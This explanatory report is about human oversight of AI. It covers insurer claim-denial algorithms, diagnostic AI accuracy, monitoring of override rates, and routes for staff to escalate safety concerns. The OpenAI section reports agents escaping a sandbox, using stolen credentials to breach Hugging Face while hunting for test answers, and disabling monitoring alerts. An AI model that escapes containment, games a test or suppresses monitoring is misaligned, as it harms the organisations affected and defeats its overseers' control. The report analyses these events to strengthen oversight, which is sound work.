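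Formally, then, a doctor can always depart from the program's estimate. The plaintiffs' best argument that this did not work in practice may be about incentives. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected length. Potter adds that staff who missed the goal risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Even if the goal applied only to an average over many patients, an employee who gave one patient an extra week would have had to shorten other patients' stays by a week in total.

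In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and on the performance, pay and discipline of the staff who recommend how much care to cover. The company must also name the members of its internal AI Review Board and produce records of how the board oversaw the program. Other companies may one day need their own boards' minutes to show that the boards asked serious questions.

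The order also mentions a US Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That timing does not prove that the program caused the increase. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action on behalf of other members. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) set a trial-ready date of December 2027.

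#### The "90% error rate"

The lawsuit over nH Predict alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals against refusals, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 refusals might include very few mistakes or thousands, since people who appeal probably have stronger cases, or more help, than those who don't. News stories and social media posts often say that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time, but the figure covers only the refusals that patients challenged.

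The same problem affects the figures for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that compete with the government's health insurance for older Americans. Potter reports that in 2023 these plans refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval. Patients appealed about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals. At least about a tenth of all refusals were therefore reversed, which is worrying even without an estimate of how many of the rest were wrong.

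#### Humana and Cigna

Humana also used nH Predict. In August 2025 a federal judge let Humana members proceed with claims that included fraud and breach of contract, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025). Humana replied in the *Rule 26F Report* (2025) that physicians decide each refusal individually, using Medicare's criteria. In July 2026 the two sides were still asking the court to change the timetable for deciding whether the case can be a class action.

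In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs suing Cigna say that its doctors used an algorithm called PxDx to refuse thousands of claims at once without meaningful medical review. Potter puts the alleged rate at about one claim a second. In March 2025, a judge let part of the suit continue. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed that arguments over class-action status run until March 2027.

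If the plaintiffs are right, Cigna's doctors could have overruled the algorithm at any time but had no realistic chance of finding a reason to do so. A company that wants to avoid such a dispute should record how often its reviewers disagree with the software, how long they spend on each file, and what happens to the careers of those who disagree most.

### When the system is better than its reviewer

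Human review is hardest to justify when the AI is much more accurate than the person checking it. Microsoft published an example in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, and revises its ideas as the answers arrive. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it does this by simulating a panel of clinical experts.

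Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians correctly diagnosed 22% from memory and 36% with textbooks and internet searches, as 박 (Park) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026). On a set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The first comparison is somewhat unfair to doctors, because a hospital would normally give such difficult cases to specialists or a team. 박 attributes this objection to TechCrunch. What doctors may consult also makes a large difference. In the 2025 version of the test, 21 general physicians who could not consult textbooks, search engines or colleagues scored 19.9%, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. The emergency result is harder to dismiss, because general physicians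 see more cases of that kind.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that both results come from a simulation that did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study of real patients. In the *Science* comparison, the doctors and the AI also worked separately, so it did not test how well a doctor would review the AI's diagnoses.

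Some arithmetic suggests that job would be difficult. In 1,000 cases like the hard ones, the AI would be right in 830 and wrong in 170. A doctor who reviewed its answers and corrected 36% of the wrong ones, or 61 cases, would still make the overall result worse by overturning more than 61 of the 830 correct diagnoses, or about one in 14. The 36% is a generous assumption, because the cases the AI gets wrong are probably harder than average.

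A company in this position has good reason to stop asking staff to second-guess every answer. It could accept overrides only when the reviewer names a fact the AI did not have, and use the time saved to check random cases and groups of cases where the AI does badly. Checking those groups matters because a high average can hide poor results in one of them, as it did at the insurer for patients just out of hospital.

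People also need to keep the skills to do the work themselves. A reviewer who has only ever checked AI decisions may not recognise a bad one. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled cannot show how AI affects skills over the years. The insurer's reviewers get regular practice because they decide each claim before they see the AI's answer. If the insurer later lets the system approve simple claims alone, it should still have staff decide some of them from scratch.

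### What to monitor

#### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect and one of the hardest to interpret. The insurer's system recommends about 300 refusals a day for patients who have not recently left hospital. In the original test, 4.7% of such refusals were wrong, which would be 14 a day. Suppose reviewers and adjudicators overturn only six a day, or 2%. At least three explanations would fit:

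| What may be happening | Wrong refusals recommended | Correctly overturned | Overturned by mistake | Wrong refusals that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system has improved, and staff catch every error | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| The system is unchanged, and staff miss most errors | 14 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| The system is unchanged, and staff overturn refusals almost at random | 14 | 0 | 6 | 14 |

A manager who sees only the 2% override rate cannot tell whether patients are losing care. A high rate is also ambiguous, because the system may be poor or the staff may distrust it without good reason.

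The nurses who re-examine 50 random refusals a week can resolve this. They identify which recommendations were wrong, and the insurer can then check whether staff had overturned them. One month's sample would contain only about nine wrong refusals, too few to reliably estimate the share that staff caught. A year's sample would contain about 120. If staff had caught 60% of those, the margin of error would be about plus or minus nine percentage points.

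#### Other measures

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of overrides | Whether people improve on the system when they disagree with it | It leaves out the errors that people accepted |
| Reversals on appeal | Mistakes that got through the whole process | Few people appeal, and their cases are not typical |
| Time per case | Decisions too fast for anyone to have read the file | Easy cases are quick, and an open file may be unread |
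| Differences between groups | Overrides that favour some customers over others | The system may make more mistakes about one group, so a higher rate may be right |
| Planted test cases | The share of known errors that staff catch | Staff may recognise the tests and take more care over them |

Overrides can introduce unfairness even if the software treats everyone alike. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This contributed to a wider racial gap in who went to jail. The Allegheny data showed no such pattern. After the launch, screeners investigated more of the highest-risk reports about both Black and white children, with a slightly larger rise for white children. The insurer should compare both the override rate and the wrong refusals that no one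 overturned by language, age, sex and region.

#### Planting test cases

A planted case is an old claim with a known answer and a deliberately wrong recommendation. The insurer adds it to the ordinary queue and removes it before anyone writes to the patient. The insurer needs to score these cases carefully. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors, researchers counted automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion, but some trainees might have made the same mistake without AI.

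In the aneurysm study, inexperienced readers failed to call the scan unremarkable 77% of the time when the AI gave a false alert and 37% of the time without AI. The alert therefore accounts for only 40 of the 77 percentage points. To measure this difference, a company should give the same planted cases to some employees without the AI's answer.

The insurer's reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation, which removes most of the risk that they will defer to it. However, they can then add a note admitting an obvious mistake. If the reviewer was in fact right, such a note could persuade the adjudicator to refuse care. The most useful planted claims for this insurer are ones that reviewers usually decide correctly, because these show how many reviewers back down when the AI disagrees.

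Judging one reviewer takes more test cases than managers might expect. Suppose a good reviewer catches 90% of planted errors and a careless one catches 60%. With five planted errors and a pass mark of four, the careless reviewer would pass about a third of the time. With 20 errors and a pass mark of 16, the careless reviewer would pass about 5% of the time and the good one would fail about 4% of the time.

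The insurer sends all these figures to the ethics review board and uses the planted cases to decide who needs training. It sets no override targets, because staff could meet them by agreeing with the system when they should not or by disagreeing at random.

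## Taking a safety concern to executives and directors

Overriding a recommendation settles one claim. An employee who thinks the whole system is unsafe, or that nobody is monitoring a dangerous test, has a harder task because they have to persuade the people who control budgets and launch dates, who usually have reasons to continue.

### The steps of the route

Suppose an analyst at the insurer discovers that the weekly sample of 50 refusals leaves out every claim that arrived by fax. The nurses therefore never check the messiest documents, and the system could exceed its error limit without anyone noticing. The analyst's manager chose the sampling software and would rather fix it after the quarter ends. The insurer's route for raising such a concern has seven steps, with time limits invented for this example.

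| Step | The insurer's rule | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report | The analyst may write to the manager, the compliance officer or an anonymous hotline. Whoever receives the report enters it in a single register that day. | Executives treat a warning by e-mail as conversation, and no record of it survives. |
| 2. Acknowledgement | The analyst hears within one working day who will decide. | Silence could mean that someone is investigating or that nobody is. |
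| 3. Named decider | The compliance officer picks a senior person whose pay and deadlines do not depend on the system. | The person who would miss the launch date decides whether to delay the launch. |
| 4. Holding decision | Within two working days, the decider stops the system, limits it or lets it run. | The investigation takes longer than the harm. |
| 5. Written answer | Within ten working days, the decider states whether the concern is right, on what evidence, and what will change. | The reply is about something else, such as the schedule. |
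| 6. Appeal | If the answer is late or unconvincing, the analyst may go to the ethics review board's chair and then to the directors' audit committee. | A manager can end the matter by saying no. |
| 7. Disclosure outside | The analyst may go to a regulator, and the company may not punish them for it. | The public learns of the fault from the people it hurt. |

In step 6, the directors should read the analyst's own words as well as a manager's summary. The space shuttle Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, killed all seven astronauts aboard. The night before, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets had advised against launching in the cold. Their managers withdrew the advice after NASA officials challenged it, and the people who gave the final approval never heard about the objection.

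Disclosure outside the company normally comes last because insiders understand a fault better and can repair it faster. But an employee should not have to work through the earlier steps if the danger is immediate or if the accused person would decide the case. Going to a regulator risks less harm to the company and to patients' privacy than going to a newspaper, because a regulator can demand documents and keep information confidential.

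### The warnings at OpenAI

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 29 September 2026) reported that two employees had e-mailed top executives months before a cyberattack by OpenAI's own AI agents. They were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, either to gauge how advanced the models were or to keep them secure. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time.

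The newspaper saw the messages, which is good evidence that the exchange took place. The claim that OpenAI added no safeguards in response comes from the employees. According to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, the employees also said staff had been raising concerns about testing for months and that the company ignored them or acted too slowly.

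#### What OpenAI and Hugging Face acknowledge

OpenAI and Hugging Face agree on the main facts of the attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. Its AI had escaped from a sandbox, a test environment meant to be isolated, and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers.

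According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a report on 26 August that experimental models had bypassed the controls separating them from the internet and compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. Hugging Face found that the agents had apparently been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said that its own customers' data and services were unaffected.

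#### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and attributes it to a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

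According to the complaint, OpenAI has said it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by supplying little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The state is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, and any profits from the alleged violations.

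These are one side's claims, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. He said in response to the earlier report about the two employees that OpenAI takes any safety concern seriously and has internal channels for raising one, but that it needed to move faster.

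#### Where the route failed

| Step | What the reporting describes | What a working route would have recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Two employees e-mailed executives about poor monitoring. | The date, the tests concerned and what monitoring was missing |
| Decider | Executives answered. Employees said that OpenAI's president and its chief information security officer made many of the day-to-day security decisions. | One named person with no responsibility for the release date |
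| Holding decision | The tests went ahead. | Whether they could continue, and with what limits |
| Written answer | The tests had to move quickly. | Whether the monitoring was adequate, and on what evidence |
| Appeal | It is unclear whether directors heard of the warning. | The date on which a directors' committee received the original e-mails |

The escalation route failed at the executives' written reply. The employees had asked whether anyone was monitoring the tests properly, but the reply was about the schedule. The employees apparently had no further step that would force somebody to answer their question.

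If executives decide to accept a risk, the record should contain a signed statement such as "We know that nobody reviews these agents' network traffic at night, and we are continuing because..." Most people would hesitate to sign that, and some would arrange the monitoring instead. The employees were not necessarily asking for a halt. OpenAI might have kept testing but cut every outside connection until someone was reading the logs.

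This is easier to judge in hindsight. Executives at a company of that size receive many warnings, and outsiders don't know how many equally alarming ones came to nothing. Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack. But if agents really were escaping for weeks beforehand, as the complaint alleges, monitoring could have detected the escapes.

Outsiders who reported faults to OpenAI had similar trouble. According to 凤凰网, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit, found a flaw that could expose a user's private ChatGPT conversations. Their report sat in the company's reward programme until one of them, Patrick Wardle, contacted friends at OpenAI and the chief information security officer directly. They responded promptly, so people at the company were willing to act, but the report had not reached them through the formal channel. Reports should reach such people even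 when the reporter has no friends at the company.

### Warnings that reached the directors

AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from November, cites five people familiar with the matter who said that some OpenAI staff began raising security concerns with top leaders and the board of directors before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some of those employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

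The employees who gave these warnings feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could steal the company's secrets, partly because anyone with access to its code could see the details of many projects. The warnings do not show that directors knew about poorly monitored tests, which are a separate danger. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores. One source said that in August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure.

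If the five people are right, reaching the directors was not enough. Part-time directors who hear a complaint and then ask the chief executive about it will usually get a reassuring reply. The directors need a way to check that reply, such as an internal auditor who reports to them, and a set date to review the matter again.

In late September 2026, OpenAI did hold back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had voiced concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports. A few days earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after new safeguards failed to keep its latest model off the internet.

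So researchers at OpenAI can change a release, but this warning came two months after a notorious attack, when a state investigation was already open. A better test of a company's escalation path is how it handles warnings before anything has gone wrong.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Employees will take a safety concern to executives or directors only if they expect to keep their jobs. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, at about the time it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach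 of trust"* quotes OpenAI as saying that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies.

The researchers dispute that the policies were clear. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the company was still developing its rules for the investigation while Korbak was the technical contact for METR. They say directors and senior executives knew that Balesni was working on commitments between companies. Wang accidentally opened a sensitive e-mail through access to an executive's inbox that the IT department had failed to remove, and reported it within minutes. The three also deny leaking to the press.

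An outsider cannot tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who misuse secrets, and it often cannot publish its evidence. But even if every dismissal was justified, colleagues may be just as afraid to speak. Korbak and colleagues write that former colleagues now have this fear, and that if conduct that was normal last month is grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

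They ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations, which is a modest and sensible request. Written rules should specify what staff may tell an embedded evaluator, who can authorise them to share more, and how quickly. Such rules would also protect the company, because a dismissal is much easier to defend if the employee had read the rule they broke. Before a company dismisses anyone who has recently raised a safety concern, someone outside that person's line of management should review the decision. The insurer gives this job to the directors' audit committee, which must already approve the dismissal of employees on the ethics review board.

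### What companies promise their staff

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff assesses severe risks and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee then decides. The directors' Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the directors can reverse it. Any employee may report a suspected breach of the framework under the company's policy on raising concerns, which also provides an anonymous hotline.

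OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California also lets the committee halt a release. When the agreement was made public, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) said that the state had won concessions to ensure safety "will be prioritized". But the power to halt releases gives the committee little control over testing, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. The committee also needs authority over dangerous tests and internal use, and someone has to tell it that they are happening.

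Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company intends to manage catastrophic risks. The May 2025 version lets staff anonymously report a possible breach to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. If the report concerns that officer's conduct, staff can send it to one or more directors instead. The company promises to protect staff from retaliation for reporting, and the officer must regularly tell the directors about substantial breaches and overall trends. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns.

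This is a clearer way to bypass the person in charge than the one OpenAI's framework describes, but it covers only breaches of the policy. An employee who thinks the company is following an inadequate policy has nothing to report under it, and policies often fail to address new dangers. The insurer's route applies to dangers to patients, whether or not anyone has broken a rule.

Each company wrote its own document and revises it often. Neither the documents nor public reporting shows how many concerns staff raised in a year, how long answers took, or how often a concern changed a decision. A company could publish those numbers without identifying anyone, and the White House accord's committees of directors could usefully ask for them.

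### What California's SB 53 requires

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has given AI developers legal duties towards some employees who report dangers. The Act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The act protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in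 damage.

A large developer must provide a reasonable process for reporting safety concerns anonymously. It must update the person who raised the concern every month on its investigation and response. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

Companies may not retaliate against a covered employee for reporting the problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct it, and they may not use a contract to prevent such a report. The employee does not have to try the internal channel first. In a lawsuit, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons.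 This demanding standard matters most when a company says it dismissed a safety researcher for another reason.

Several gaps remain:

- An engineer who stumbles on a danger while building a product may not be a covered employee, and contractors are not. California's general whistleblower law covers more people, but mainly for reports that someone has broken the law.
- Evaluators and journalists are not on the list of people to whom an employee may safely speak.
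- The monthly updates belong to the anonymous process. Employees who simply e-mail an executive, as the two at OpenAI did, may be protected from retaliation without being owed any reply.
- A warning that tests are poorly monitored may not amount to a "specific and substantial danger" until something has escaped.

The last gap is smaller than it looks, because the act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An employee who reasonably believes that the company is breaking its framework can therefore report that as a violation of the act. A company that promises more in its framework gives its staff more to report, which may tempt it to promise less.

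The timetable is slow for this technology. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, whereas a report filed just after one quarterly briefing could wait three months for the next. The European Union's general whistleblower directive gives organizations seven days to acknowledge a report and up to three months to provide feedback. Both timetables are legal minimums, and a company that runs dangerous tests should respond within hours. The insurer is not subject to SB 53 because it doesn't train such models, but it could copy the monthly updates and the rule about accused directors at almost no cost.

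### The price of letting people stop things

Deadlines measured in hours are of little use if nobody may act before a committee meets. Giving people the authority to stop work immediately solves this but carries risks. They will sometimes be wrong, a delay can itself hurt customers, and a manager might use a safety stop to hold up a rival's project. Colleagues also stop taking alarms seriously after enough false ones.

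Stopping is worthwhile when the chance that it prevents the harm, multiplied by the size of the harm, exceeds the cost of stopping. Suppose, for illustration, that pausing a developer's test for a day costs $1 million and an escape would cost $200 million. The pause is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.5% chance of preventing the escape, so most good stops would look like false alarms afterwards. A real developer could calculate the cost of a delay much more reliably than the cost of an accident, which biases decisions against stopping.

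If the insurer's system stops recommending refusals for two working days, about 300 claims a day need a second reviewer for ten minutes each. At $40 an hour, each pause costs $4,000. Suppose only one pause in ten finds a real fault, and that without the pause, four patients a day would have lost their care over the next 25 working days. The insurer would spend $40,000 to protect 100 patients, or $400 each, which is much less than the $1,500 at stake in a typical claim. Even if only one pause in 30 found a real fault, the cost would be $1,200 per patient, still below $1,500.

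#### How other industries do it

Raising an alarm in a Toyota factory causes little disruption. A worker who sees a fault pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. The line stops only if they haven't solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that workstation. A red team could work the same way. Any tester could raise an alarm, and the test would stop automatically unless an engineer who wasn't running it checked the logs within 15 minutes.

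American offshore drilling rules let anyone on a rig stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Work resumes only when the person with ultimate authority on the rig decides that the danger has passed, and that decision goes on record. This division of authority seems right for AI too, because work may need to stop quickly, while deciding when to restart takes judgment. It also keeps any delay caused by one nervous employee short.

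In aviation and drilling, people seem to use stop authority too little. Many airlines have a no-blame policy for pilots who abandon a landing, yet the Flight Safety Foundation has estimated that crews abandon only about 3% of the approaches that are unstable enough to require it. The Deepwater Horizon crew also had the authority to stop work, but nobody used it in time to prevent the 2010 blowout, which killed 11 people. Stopping is awkward when everyone else wants to finish. A company that has granted stop authority but seen no stops in a year should find out why before treating that as a good sign.

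Critics can fairly reply that a drilling crew stops for physical signs such as a pressure reading, while AI staff may disagree about whether there is any danger. It helps to agree on some triggers in advance, such as stopping a test if an agent contacts an address outside the sandbox or if monitoring fails for more than ten minutes. The automatic stop should depend on equipment that the agents cannot reach. Boone notes that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

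The insurer gives more people the power to make small stops than large ones. All the limits are invented.

| What stops | Who may stop it | For how long | Who restarts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | Any tester | Up to 24 hours | An engineer from outside the test |
| Recommended refusals | Any nurse who checks the weekly sample, or any two employees from different departments | Two working days | The ethics review board's chair |
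| Recommended refusals, if the danger may last longer | The ethics review board's chair and one outside member | 14 days | The ethics review board |
| The whole system, including approvals | The chief medical officer or the directors' audit committee | Until the next directors' meeting | The directors |

Employees cannot make the last kind of stop on their own, because it would send patients back to waiting nine days for a nurse. Anyone who stops something in good faith faces no penalty, even if the concern proves unfounded. Each stop gets a short written review, and the audit committee reads the reviews every quarter to see whether people are stopping work too often, too rarely, or mainly on other departments' projects.
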